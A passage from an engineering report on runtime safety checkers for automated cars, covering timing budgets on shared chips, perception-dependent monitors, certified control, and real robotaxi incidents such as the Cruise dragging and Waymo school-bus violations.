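The RSS distance of 42 metres assumes that the car brakes within half a second of the gap becoming too short. Every step from the radar measurement to full braking has to finish within that half second. The table uses assumed figures for a checker that runs ten times a second, and applies Zhang and Ma's largest slowdown, a factor of 2.5, to the two steps that run as software on the shared chip.

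| Step | Network idle | Network running |
|---|---|---|
| Radar measures and sends data | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| Software calculates the gap | 40 ms | 100 ms |
| Longest wait for the checker's next cycle | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| Checker tests the plan | 20 ms | 50 ms |
| Command reaches the brakes | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| Brakes build up to 6 m/s² | 250 ms | 250 ms |
| Total | 480 ms | 570 ms |
| Minimum gap at 30 m/s | 41 m | 45 m |

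The car has 20 milliseconds to spare when the network is idle but is 70 milliseconds late when the network is running. If its makers tested the checker alone and kept the 42-metre gap, the car would be about 3 metres too close and, in the worst case, would hit the stationary car in front at about 6 m/s.

Each additional 100 milliseconds adds 4.7 metres to the minimum gap, because the formula lets the planner accelerate until the brakes act.

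The makers could accept the delay and enforce 45 metres. This is safe only if the slowdown never exceeds 2.5 times, which a measurement can't establish. At a slowdown of 88 times, the two software steps would take more than 5 seconds, and the car would travel about 160 metres before the checker finished.

The makers could instead add a watchdog that orders braking whenever the two software steps together take more than 80 milliseconds. The total would then never exceed 500 milliseconds, and the 42-metre gap would be valid again, however much the network uses the memory. But the steps take 150 milliseconds when the network is running at full load, so the car would brake every time that happened. To make the car both safe against delay and drivable, the makers need to add the watchdog and reduce contention, or move the two steps off the shared chip.

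### A hypervisor-based Simplex

Nesti and colleagues combined several of these defences in a pendulum and a rover controlled by neural networks. In each system, one chip hosted two virtual machines. The "rich" one ran the network on Linux, and the "safe" one ran the monitor and the fallback controller. The hypervisor, CLARE, also partitioned the cache and reserved memory bandwidth. Three of the seven authors work for Accelerat, the company that makes CLARE.

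For the pendulum, only the safe machine had access to the sensors and the motor. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor checked whether the fallback could still recover the pendulum and whether a fresh command had arrived from the network. If either check failed, the fallback took over, so a late command did not leave the pendulum uncontrolled.

The control loop had a period of 4 milliseconds. Over 10,000 samples, the round trip from the safe machine to the network took between 0.289 and 3.976 milliseconds, so the slowest finished with less than 1% of the period to spare. A longer run could include a slower trip, but the freshness check covers that case.

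For the rover, the safe machine received the lidar data and drove the motors. The monitor limited the speed to 1.5 or 1 m/s as obstacles came closer and stopped the rover when they were very close. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle. When they doubled the network's speed commands to imitate a cyberattack, the monitor still enforced its limits and the rover finished the course without a collision.

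These experiments show that the structure works on real hardware, but they provide little evidence about contention. The pendulum's network had only 769 parameters, the rover's was also tiny, and both ran on ordinary processor cores. Nesti and colleagues leave accelerated networks to future work. They also did not compare timing with and without the cache and bandwidth controls, so the experiments don't show how much those controls contributed. On the rover, the monitor and the network also shared the lidar, a possible common cause of failure that a hypervisor can't remove.

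### What chip makers claim

Analog Devices' *Freedom from Interference*, a chip maker's explanation for its customers, is frank about the difficulty. Most chips have a single ASIL throughout because mixing ratings within one chip is hard. Its example is a chip that carries video from a front camera, rated ASIL B, and a reversing camera, rated QM. The company describes three ways to stop the QM channel from disturbing the other:

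- Separate the channels completely, with their own clocks, power supplies and memories. This is the most effective option and the most expensive, and it is usually feasible only in a new design.
- Use the chip's own diagnostics to detect a fault in the QM channel and switch that channel off. This works only if the maker developed the hardware of both channels to an ASIL.
- Detect the damage elsewhere in the car, for example with end-to-end protection from the camera to the main computer.

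For a driving computer, the second option would mean building the GPU's hardware to an ASIL even though the planner running on it is QM. The diagnostics could then detect a GPU fault before it disturbed the checker, but they would not detect software that used too much bandwidth on a working GPU.

ZVEI stresses that a chip's ASIL is valid only if the car meets the chipmaker's assumptions of use. An ASIL D label therefore doesn't prove that a particular planner can't delay a particular checker. The carmaker has to prove this for its own software.

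Outsiders can check little of this, because makers usually share safety manuals and assessors' reports only with their customers. The independent tests of Orin by Pradhan, Sullivan, Martín and their colleagues all used development boards. These tests show what the hardware allows, but a production car may have a different operating system and stricter limits. No published test seems to cover a production driving computer that runs a neural planner beside an ASIL D checker.

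## Checkers that rely on learned perception

Putting the checker on its own chip stops the planner from corrupting or delaying it. But if the checker still relies on a neural network to perceive the road, an error by that network can cause the checker to approve a plan that leads to a crash, even if the checker itself works perfectly.

Suppose the motorway car is travelling at 30 m/s and a lorry has broken down in its lane, 90 metres ahead. A perception network turns the sensor data into an object list, which gives the position, size and speed of each road user. Both the planner and the checker read this list. The list contains a van in the next lane and a coach behind, but the network has missed the lorry. The checker calculates the correct distance to the van and the coach, finds nothing in the car's lane and approves the plan to carry on. If the network detects the lorry one second later,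 60 metres remain. The car travels 15 metres before the brakes act and hits the lorry at about 19 m/s (68 km/h).

Developing the checker's program to ASIL D would not have helped, because the program worked correctly. The RSS proof has the same gap, since it assumes the true distance to every vehicle is known.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviews four fatal crashes of cars under automated control for which investigators had published reports. In three, the system didn't detect a truck, a white semi-trailer or a crash attenuator (a cushion in front of a barrier) in the car's path. In the fourth, the system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and eventually ignored them. The paper doesn't claim that these errors caused the crashes, and four cases can't show how common such errors are.

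### Which inputs the two elements share

A checker can share several kinds of input with the doer, and each passes on different errors.

| Shared input | Errors that reach both elements | What the checker can still catch |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Blind spots, misalignment, glare, spray | The network's misreading of good data |
| Object list | All of the above, plus missed objects and wrong positions, speeds or classes | Plans that go too close to a listed object |
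| Predictions | All of the above, plus wrong guesses about what others will do | Plans that conflict with the predicted movements |
| Map and localisation | Outdated road layouts, a position in the wrong lane | Plans that go too close to objects the sensors measure directly |

Sharing the object list is the worst choice for detecting the lorry, because if the lorry is missing from the list, the checker has no sign that it exists. Localisation errors can cause similar failures. If the car's estimated position is 3.5 metres too far to one side, about the width of a lane, the checker can measure the distance to the lorry correctly and still place it in the next lane.

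Sharing only raw data passes on the fewest errors, but something then has to interpret the data for the checker.

### Certified control

Jackson, Richmond and colleagues argue in *Certified Control* (2021) that a monitor must be simple enough to verify, sensitive enough to prevent collisions in a wide range of conditions, and tolerant enough not to intervene unnecessarily. They considered giving the monitor its own simplified perception system but concluded that such a monitor couldn't have all three properties.

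A simple lidar monitor has trouble in snow because it can't distinguish snowflakes from obstacles. If it ignores close reflections until they make up 10% of the points, it misses a motorcycle that covers less than 10% of the view. If it reacts to fewer points, it may brake for snow on an empty road. An algorithm that filters out the snow would solve this, but engineers would then have to verify that algorithm too.

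Their design leaves the filtering to the doer and has the monitor check the result. With each proposed action, the doer supplies a certificate, which contains sensor readings selected to show that the action is safe. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the doer can choose among them but can't alter or invent any. For driving straight on, the check works as follows:

1. The lidar measures a set of points. Each point shows that the laser light met nothing on its way there.
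2. The doer discards the reflections it attributes to snow and selects points that cover the lane ahead.
3. The monitor checks that every point is beyond the car's stopping distance, that the points reach the edges of the lane, and that the spaces between neighbouring points stay below set limits.
4. If any check fails, the monitor blocks the action.

The proof relies on the fact that if neighbouring points on a line are at most δ apart, any object longer than δ must cover at least one of them. An obstacle longer than δ within the stopping distance would therefore produce a point there, and the certificate would fail. If the network mistook the lorry's reflections for noise and discarded them, the certificate would have a gap where the lorry is and fail the spacing check.

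The monitor has 32 lines of code, and Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the code meets its specification. The doer's program has 2,162 lines and did only basic snow filtering, without machine learning. The researchers tested the design on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for fallen branches. The monitor accepted the doer's certificates when the road beyond the confetti was clear, and rejected them when they altered the doer so that it wrongly filtered out the cables.

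The lidar certificate has several limits on a real motorway:

- *Size and shape.* An object can escape if it is narrower or flatter than the allowed spacing, such as a thin pole. The rows of a lidar also spread out with distance. If they are 0.2 degrees apart, the spacing is 11 centimetres at 31 metres, the stopping distance at 60 km/h, but 31 centimetres at 90 metres. A 20-centimetre piece of debris could lie between two rows at motorway range.
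- *Harmless objects.* The monitor can't tell a paper bag from a rock of the same size, so it brakes for both.
- *Moving traffic.* The check requires an empty lane for the whole stopping distance, as if everything ahead were stationary. At 30 m/s that is 90 metres, more than twice the 42 metres that RSS requires behind a moving car. Jackson and colleagues suggest adding RSS rules to the certificates, but the monitor would then need evidence of the other car's speed.
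- *Empty space.* A laser beam that hits nothing returns no point. On an open, flat road, the doer may have no evidence for the upper part of the lane.

The certificate in the experiment also includes the spacing limits and the lane edges. In a production car, the monitor would have to store the spacing limits itself, since a faulty doer could otherwise allow five-metre gaps between points. This is harder to do for the lane edges because they come from perception.

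Jackson and colleagues designed a second certificate for this. The doer submits its proposed lane lines with the signed camera image. The monitor checks that the lines are parallel and the right distance apart, then uses conventional image processing to look for matching marks. On recorded drives, it caught several errors by openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, but it failed when paint had faded or when queuing cars hid the lines. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop.

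The camera check accepted parallel strips of tape as lane lines even though one strip was on a raised platform. A version that also required lidar points on the ground rejected the tape, but it relied on the doer's estimate of where the ground was. Lidar points are physical evidence of free space, while lane lines are a convention that has to be interpreted.

Signing adds little delay if engineers choose the method well. Signing and verifying 100 points took 1.4 milliseconds with a shared secret but 506 milliseconds with a common public-key method. The lidar experiment did not include signatures. A signature doesn't show that data are recent, so the lane experiment added timestamps and rejected images older than 0.8 seconds. A car at 30 m/s travels 24 metres in that time, so the motorway car would need a much stricter limit.

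### A lidar detector with provable limits

The checker can also interpret the lidar data itself, using an algorithm simple enough to analyse. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) analyses Depth Clustering, a conventional algorithm that uses geometry to separate points on the road surface from points on obstacles. The algorithm processes about 170,000 points in 40 milliseconds on one core of a small embedded computer.

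They first reduced the task to what collision avoidance requires. A car avoids every obstacle if it stays out of the combined area they occupy, so the detector doesn't have to classify them. Height matters only for deciding whether the car can pass underneath. The detector doesn't need to find an object hidden completely behind another, because avoiding the nearer one is enough.

Overestimating a distance invalidates the safety calculation, while underestimating it only makes the car brake early. The detector therefore needs a strict bound on how far it can overestimate, and the checker must assume that the error is always that large.

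The main result is a detection rule. The algorithm always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ ax + b

where a and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. Engineers can turn this into a speed limit. For example, suppose a = 0.005, b = 0.1 metres and the detector overestimates distances by at most 1 metre. With half a second before braking at 6 m/s², the limits are:

| Obstacle height | Detection guaranteed within | Highest safe speed |
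|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 180 m | 156 km/h |
| 50 cm | 80 m | 101 km/h |
| 30 cm | 40 m | 68 km/h |
| 15 cm | 10 m | 28 km/h |

With these figures, a checker at 108 km/h could guarantee to detect a stopped lorry in time, but not a 30-centimetre object that had fallen onto the road. The engineers would have to accept that risk, lower the speed or buy a better lidar. No comparable rule exists for a perception network.

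The guarantee covers only conditions in which the lidar receives usable reflections. Dark surfaces return less light, and fog and spray scatter it, so a proof about the algorithm gives little assurance that it will detect a black car in heavy spray unless engineers also bound what the sensor delivers. The rule doesn't cover holes in the road. Bansal and colleagues analyzed only missed obstacles, so the guarantee doesn't limit how often the detector reports something that isn't there.

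Perception Simplex, like the same group's Synergistic Redundancy design, uses this detector as a checker. The checker compares the network's detections with those of the lidar detector, and if the network has missed an obstacle that the car might hit, it brakes the car to a full stop. The guarantee assumes stationary obstacles. It also holds for vehicles moving away, which include most traffic ahead on a motorway, but not for a car that cuts in from the side. Bansal and colleagues also assume that data between the two layers always arrive on time and intact. On a shared chip, engineers have to ensure this separately.

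### Letting the checker use a learned output

A checker that treats every nearby object as a threat brakes too often. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) try to reduce unnecessary braking by letting the two layers exchange information in both directions.

When a plan fails the check, the verified layer can send the planner the constraint that the plan broke, such as the position of a missed obstacle, and ask for a new plan. The car follows the new plan only if it passes the same check, and otherwise brakes. Asking for a new plan can't weaken the protection as long as the check is sound and a safe braking action is always available.

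In the other direction, the verified layer uses some of the network's outputs, which safety standards normally rule out. Bansal and colleagues divide these outputs according to how they relate to the obstacle detector that the layer is checking:

- The layer must not use outputs that feed into the learned obstacle detector, because one error could then make both detectors fail.
- They exclude outputs that depend on the learned obstacle detector, because these would create a loop that their analysis doesn't cover.
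- The layer may use outputs with no path to or from the obstacle detector. Their example is lane detection.

With lane information, the layer brakes fully for an obstacle in the car's own lane, just releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores anything further away. If lane detection works, the car has the same protection against missed obstacles as in Perception Simplex.

If both lane detection and obstacle detection fail, the cooperative design is more likely to behave dangerously than Perception Simplex. Suppose a lane error alone leads to dangerous behaviour with probability f₁, a missed obstacle alone does so with probability f₂, and a lane error misleads the verified layer with probability f₃. When both errors occur, the probability of dangerous behaviour is f₁ for Perception Simplex, f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ for the cooperative design, and f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no checker.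 With assumed values of f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, these probabilities are 20%, 56% and 92%.

Both errors can easily have the same cause. Under the paper's definition, two functions are independent if neither feeds the other, even if they read the same sensors. In the tested network, lane and obstacle detection use the same camera and lidar data, so a dirty lens could degrade both.

Bansal and colleagues compare the assumption that lane detection works to the usual assumption that the brakes work, since a car that misjudges its lane is dangerous anyway. The comparison is weak for an integrity rating because engineers can develop brakes to ASIL D, while the lane detector is part of the QM network. If the checker ignores an obstacle based on the lane detector's output, an error in that output can violate the safety goal, so the lane detector would need a rating too.

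They tested the design in the CARLA simulator, in clear daylight without other traffic. They recorded driving commands on an empty road, then added an obstacle and replayed the commands. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the network alone crashed in all ten runs, and both protected versions stopped every time. With the obstacle near the lane but not in it, the network alone finished all ten runs. Perception Simplex finished only one because it stopped for the harmless obstacle, and the cooperative version finished seven.

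Perception Simplex finished only once, which supports Jackson and colleagues' prediction that a checker with simple perception would be hard to make tolerant. The seven finishes suggest that lane information helps, but ten runs are too few to show by how much. The lidar also delivered data only twice a second, so a car at motorway speed would travel 15 metres between measurements.

The driving network in CARLA couldn't accept constraints, so the team tested replanning with a different planner in another simulator. The car completed 29 of 39 runs there, mostly because the planner sometimes changed lanes before the car reached the braking zone.

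### Separate sensors and corrupted measurements

None of these designs helps if the shared sensor does not detect the lorry. The carmaker could give the checker its own radar and lidar and leave the cameras to the planner, though heavy spray could still affect all three.

The lidar and camera data have to stay separate until the comparison. In the implementation that Kirchner and colleagues sketch, software projects the lidar points onto the camera image, fills in the missing depth values and feeds the combined data to one network. If the lidar and camera are misaligned, the network's input already contains the error.

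If a checker uses several sensors, its designers also need to know how many can be wrong before it can no longer decide whether to intervene. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) gives the limit for a linear system in which an attacker controls up to q measurement channels and the checker may interrupt the doer only after the system leaves a predefined region. Under these conditions, the checker can guarantee safety if and only if the safety-relevant quantity can still be determined after any 2q channels are removed.

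For example, suppose three sensors measure the gap to the car in front and at most one is wrong. Deleting any two still leaves one that gives the gap, so the condition holds and the checker can trust the two readings that agree. With only two sensors, reading 40 and 90 metres, it can't tell which is wrong. The number is 2q because the checker has to allow for two explanations, one in which the corrupted channels are wrong and one in which an equal number of correct channels are. The false values can be anything, so the result covers ordinary faults as well as attacks. However, spray that corrupts two sensors at once counts as two corrupted channels.

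Below this threshold, the monitor can still keep the system safe by intervening whenever any explanation that fits the measurements implies danger. In the example, the monitor would act on the 40-metre reading. It would never miss a real danger, but one faulty sensor could stop the car repeatedly, and an attacker could trigger the fallback at will.

In a simulation, a monitor that relied on the wrong explanation never intervened. Its estimate of the danger shrank while the true state reached more than 50 times the safe limit.

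Adding a trusted channel, one that cannot be corrupted, can sharply increase the number of corrupted channels a monitor tolerates. In Al-Eryani's model of a mobile phone network with six untrusted channels, the monitor tolerated one corrupted channel when it also had two trusted ones. With a third trusted channel, it tolerated corruption of all six, because the trusted measurements were then sufficient alone. For the motorway car, this favours a few highly rated sensors over a larger number of unrated ones.

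Al-Eryani also shows that a monitor that reads only messages from the agents it supervises tolerates no corruption. In a test with five agents, every agent honestly reported what it had seen, and the reports agreed well enough to keep trust scores from collapsing, but the system still left its safe region. A checker that reads only the network's object list has the same weakness, because the network's errors can affect all of its input.

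The exact condition holds only if the measurements have no noise and the reaction is instant. With bounded noise, the cautious monitor remains safe, but it can leave the doer in control only if the measurements separate safe from dangerous states by a wide enough margin. Al-Eryani also estimated the model from simulated data, and an error of about 0.14% raised the calculated number of tolerable corrupted channels from one to three, although the true number was still one. The work is a single-author preprint. It studies a simplified phone network, so engineers would have to derive the corresponding condition for a car's motion and sensors.

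### Checkers that are themselves learned

Some proposed checkers are neural networks. An out-of-distribution detector estimates how much an input differs from the doer's training data, on the assumption that the doer is less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. Cofer's taxiing aircraft had such a monitor.

Unfamiliarity doesn't reliably indicate error, because the network may miss a lorry in an ordinary daylight scene that resembles thousands of training images, and may handle an unusual scene correctly. False alarms also add up quickly. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of familiar images and the car processes ten images a second, it raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Requiring five flagged images in a row would remove many of these, but would delay the reaction by up to half a second.

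Giving such a detector an ASIL is difficult for the same reasons as giving the planner one. The detector also couldn't meet the whole safety requirement by itself, as the D(D) element of a D(D) + QM(D) split must, because a familiar scene can still have an obstacle in the road. Engineers can use it as an additional QM measure, for example to slow the car down, but it can't justify the planner's low rating.

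A very small network that takes only two speeds and a gap as inputs may be an exception, because researchers could plausibly prove that it never approves an unsafe distance. But the RSS formula already performs this check and is easier to verify.

A learned component that combines redundant channels has the same problem. Kirchner and colleagues compare the way their network merges its sensor branches to hardware voting. Unlike a two-out-of-three voter, which follows a fixed rule that engineers can inspect, their network learns how much weight to give each branch, so the merging step would need its own safety argument.

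### End-to-end models

An end-to-end driving model is a single network that takes in sensor data and produces a path or driving commands. It doesn't need an object list, so it doesn't supply the one a checker needs to apply distance rules.

Developers can train the model to produce an object list as an additional output. TransFuser++, the research model in the Synergistic Simplex tests, outputs its detections and lane estimates. But the path may not depend on the list. The model might steer around an object that isn't listed, or list an object and drive towards it. A checker could catch the second error, but not a path towards a lorry that the model failed to list. The list also comes from the same network as the path, so it gives the checker no independent information.

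Jackson and colleagues see a deeper problem for certified control, which assumes that designers can justify the doer's decisions with a logical argument. An end-to-end model comes with no such argument. A separate program might still build the certificate by selecting lidar points that show the model's proposed path is clear. That program could be QM, since the monitor would check whether the evidence supports the path. Nobody would need to know why the model chose it.

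Carmakers can also build a checker that doesn't use the model's perception of the road. Werling and colleagues' 2025 account of BMW's traffic-jam system describes checks based on the individual sensors, separate from the comfort channel that does the normal driving. BMW doesn't present these checks as a remedy for end-to-end models, but they would need only the planned path from such a model. The channels that run them still rely on imperfect perception, so BMW kept all three channels at ASIL B in its worked example. For the motorway car, the checker would need its own ASIL D measurement of whether the lane is clear up to 90 metres ahead.

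## Hazards that a distance-and-speed envelope misses

Suppose the motorway car's checker had a perfect ASIL D measurement of the position and speed of everything around it. It could then keep the car from hitting any of those things, as long as other road users behaved as assumed. That isn't enough for the coverage condition, because some dangerous driving breaks no rule about distance or speed. Such driving falls into five classes:

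- *Harm already under way.* If a person is trapped under the car and the road ahead is clear, a distance rule lets the car drive off.
- *Objects whose meaning matters more than their place.* A car can drive over a downed power line or a fire hose, and police tape offers no resistance at all. A checker that measures them perfectly still has to know what they are.
- *Legal and social duties.* Drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading children, obey a police officer's hand signals and keep out of emergency scenes. A car can break these duties while staying metres away from everyone.
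- *Places where stopping is dangerous.* Most envelopes count a stationary car as safe, even on a level crossing or in front of a fire station.
- *Road users who break the assumptions.* The rules limit how hard other cars brake and how fast pedestrians move, and real people sometimes exceed those limits.

### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco

A robotaxi crash in October 2023 involved several of these classes of hazard. The operator, Cruise (2024), submitted to California's utilities regulator a root-cause analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines in that analysis with those in a law firm's report on Cruise's response.

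The empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light beside a human-driven Nissan. After the light turned green and both cars pulled away, a pedestrian stepped onto the crossing on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. During the 2.6 seconds she took to cross its lane, the robotaxi sped up from about 9 to 22 km/h, because its learned model predicted that she would be out of the way by the time it arrived.

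The pedestrian left the robotaxi's lane, but oncoming traffic forced her to stop in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at 35 km/h without braking, carried her for 1.7 seconds and threw her into the robotaxi's path, about 6.5 metres ahead of it. The robotaxi hit her at 30 km/h, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later it moved off and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

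The car moved because its software had misclassified the collision. The software used the tracks of nearby objects just before the impact to work out which part of the car had made contact. The pedestrian was so close that the lidar sensors used for this could detect only her raised leg, and the software classified the collision as a side impact. The car was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to stop in the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong, so it pulled forward to find a better place to stop.

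Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. It relied on data from Cruise, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present the company as favourably as possible.

A distance-and-speed checker would probably have allowed the car to accelerate towards the crossing. Based on the speeds in the timeline, the car was still roughly 20 metres away when the pedestrian left the car's lane, and it could have stopped in about 6 metres. But California law requires drivers to slow down or otherwise take care when they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

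Her fall into the lane broke the assumptions, since no limit on walking speed covers a person thrown by another car. Exponent wrote that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her. Koopman instead concludes from the same analysis that immediate braking once she entered the lane would have prevented contact. Whether braking could have prevented contact depends heavily on the delay. With no delay, the car needed to brake at about 5 m/s². After half a second, the response time of the motorway car's fallback, it would have needed about 14 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can deliver.

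A better rule would have made the robotaxi slow down earlier. It had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision between them, but its planner considered only conflicts with its own path. A checker with this rule would need to predict how other road users affect one another, which is difficult to do to ASIL D.

The dragging would have been much easier to prevent. The checker needed a rule that once the car has touched anything that might be a person, it stays still until someone confirms that everybody is clear. This rule requires only that the car detect a contact. The robotaxi did detect it, and its collision software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person. The rule would have worked even though the car misidentified the side of the impact, had a wrong map and lost track of the pedestrian.

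Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote assistance after any collision. Cruise's remote operators connected within five seconds, but by then the car had been moving for up to three seconds. It stopped only because the pedestrian's body made a wheel slip, which triggered a response designed for vehicle malfunctions. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

A car that follows this rule stays put after every bump and blocks the road. Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to have its cars clear the lane by themselves.

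### Stopped school buses

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, illegally passed a school bus that was picking up pupils. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigator NTSB, the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended, in clear daylight on a road with no central divider. The robotaxi, which was empty and coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop.

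The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Michigan, who answered "No". The robotaxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed, and nobody was hurt.

The car stayed lanes away from the bus, so it would not have broken a distance rule. A checker could slow the car in case a child ran out from behind the bus. With the half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², the car could drive at about 19 km/h and stop in time for a child who appeared 5 metres ahead. But driving past at that speed would still break the law, which requires the car to stop and stay stopped.

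The checker needed a short rule: stop for a school bus with active signals and wait until the signals end. To apply it, the checker would have to tell a school bus from other buses, flashing red lights from other lights, and an extended stop arm from a folded one. In most states it would also have to know whether a median divides the road, because oncoming drivers on a divided road often don't have to stop. The robotaxi in Austin seems to have had such a rule, since it stopped and asked the right question, but it then acted on a wrong answer.

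If a remote assistant's reply can release the car, the assistant and the video they see are part of the safety mechanism. A stricter checker would require the car's own perception and the assistant to agree before the car moved off. This would have kept the car in place if its own cameras had detected the stop arms, but it would also make cars block lanes more often.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo robotaxi passed a school bus in Atlanta. Waymo then updated its software and issued a recall in December. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the regulator began a second inquiry in November 2026 because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Austin's school district documented 19 violations,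 including one in which the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Atlanta's schools recorded six. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

### Floodwater and closed lanes

Sometimes the doer reacts to a hazard and still drives into it. *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes NHTSA's description of a defect that let the cars "slow and then drive into standing water" on faster roads. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in April 2026, after an empty robotaxi entered a flooded lane in San Antonio.

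A distance rule treats the surface of water as flat road. The checker would need a rule against entering water of unknown depth, and it would have to recognise water and estimate its depth. The lidar certificates of Jackson and colleagues might stop the car without that rule, since still water can reflect laser light away and leave a gap in the evidence. But a thin film of rain could leave similar gaps and stop the car on a drivable road.

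An empty closed lane may be the clearest piece of road in sight, so a checker that measures only distances would approve entering it. *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* (CBS News) reports that robotaxis drove past ramp-closure signs. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles twice in November 2026, once for entering closed freeway lanes and once for not staying stopped when police signalled by hand. To catch closed lanes, the checker would need to recognise the signs and cones, or receive a reliable and current list of closures.

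### What falls back on the planner

If the checker doesn't cover a hazard, the requirement for that hazard goes back to the learned component with its integrity rating, as with Skoglund and colleagues' battery monitor.

The table shows this for a driverless car whose checker enforces distances, speeds and the rule about staying still after a contact. The classes are illustrative. Controllability is C3 in every row, which assumes that nobody can reliably prevent the harm.

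| Hazard | Severity and exposure | Rating | What carries the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting the car in front | S3, E4 | ASIL D | Checker and fallback |
| Dragging a person after a collision | S3, E1 | ASIL A | Checker and fallback |
| Passing a stopped school bus | S3, E2 | ASIL B | Planner |
| Entering a closed lane with workers in it | S3, E2 | ASIL B | Planner |
| Driving into deep water | S3, E1 | ASIL A | Planner |
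| Ignoring a police officer's signal | S2, E2 | ASIL A | Planner |

The planner in this example has to meet ASIL B rather than QM, because ASIL B is the highest rating among the hazards left to it. The perception it relies on has to meet ASIL B too. Even a hazard in the lowest exposure class is rated ASIL A if it can kill and nobody can control it. The evidence requirements of any ASIL are hard to meet with a neural network, so a checker that covers five hazards out of six makes it only slightly easier for the developers to comply with ISO 26262.

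The integrity rating can disappear if engineers describe the car's function too narrowly. Werling and colleagues give the example of potholes. If the specification omits adapting speed to bad road surfaces, engineers following the ISO 26262 analysis find no malfunction, set no safety requirement and add no safety mechanism. Omitting school buses from the specification would have the same effect.

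Such hazards fall under ISO 21448, which has no ASILs. As Abbaspour and colleagues describe it, engineers still have to compare the remaining risk with an acceptance criterion, such as being no more dangerous than a competent human driver. They then turn the criterion into test targets for particular kinds of scenario. For the school bus, the developers would have to show how often the planner passes a bus with active signals, under all the conditions in which it meets one. The checker was supposed to make this kind of statistical claim about the network itself unnecessary.

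### Adding rules to the envelope

Engineers can give the checker more rules. Temporal logic, the kind of notation that Yang and Wang's FAME framework turns into monitors, can express many traffic laws. The school-bus rule would be:

always (school bus ahead ∧ signals active ∧ road undivided → stop, and stay stopped until the signals end)

A program that checks this formula is small enough to develop to ASIL D. But the three conditions on the left come from perception, and if any of them is wrongly false, the formula is satisfied whatever the car does. Yang and Wang's monitor failed in this way when the detector labelled pedestrians as statues, and in Austin the remote assistant's "No" had the same effect. Writing the law in logic removes ambiguity about what the car must do, but doesn't help the car recognise when the law applies.

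Traffic laws also have exceptions. A police officer can wave drivers through a red light, and a driver may need to cross a solid line to get around a broken-down lorry. A checker that ignores these exceptions will block legitimate driving, but handling them requires even more perception.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) extends the envelope from the car's surroundings to its whole journey. A mission consists of checkpoints to pass, a goal, restricted regions to avoid and a budget, such as the remaining fuel. Before the car carries out a high-level command, the monitor simulates the next steps and checks at each one whether the car is still far enough from other vehicles and the edge of the road, and whether it can still complete the mission. If either check fails, a fallback slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

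They tested this in a simple motorway simulator by making the planner skip checkpoints, enter restricted regions or waste its budget. Each method drove 108 runs:

| Method | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Restricted-region violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Simplex monitor for driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Monitor that checks the mission's present state | 44% | 41% | 29% |
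| Monitor that predicts driving safety and mission | 73% | 59% | 15% |

The Simplex monitor scored zero because its design gave it no information about the mission. The last two rows show that prediction matters here, as it does for following distances, because the monitor of the present state detected many faults but usually too late to save the mission. Prediction takes only 0.08 milliseconds per step.

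The new monitor is still far too weak to serve as a safety mechanism, because it missed about four in ten faults. Only the restricted regions resemble the hazards in this section, and the simulator gave the monitor their exact locations. On a real freeway, the monitor would have to identify closed lanes from signs, cones or a map. The experiment shows that checking a car's route is worthwhile when the restrictions are known, but it does not show how to identify them.

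### Restricting where the car may drive

The alternative is to keep the planner away from hazards that the checker can't cover, as the coverage rule in ASTM's runtime assurance standard requires. As an interim remedy for the flooding defect, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). Regulators can also impose restrictions. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred Waymo from the state's freeways before the recalls, according to Chen's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (2026).

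A checker can easily enforce a ban on freeways, because it needs only a reliable position and a fixed map. A weather limit is harder to enforce, because a system has to determine when the rain is too heavy and which roads might flood. If that system has a low integrity rating, its errors can put the car back on the flooded road. Abbaspour and colleagues' hands-off driving feature had this weakness, because QM perception software determined whether the road was suitable.

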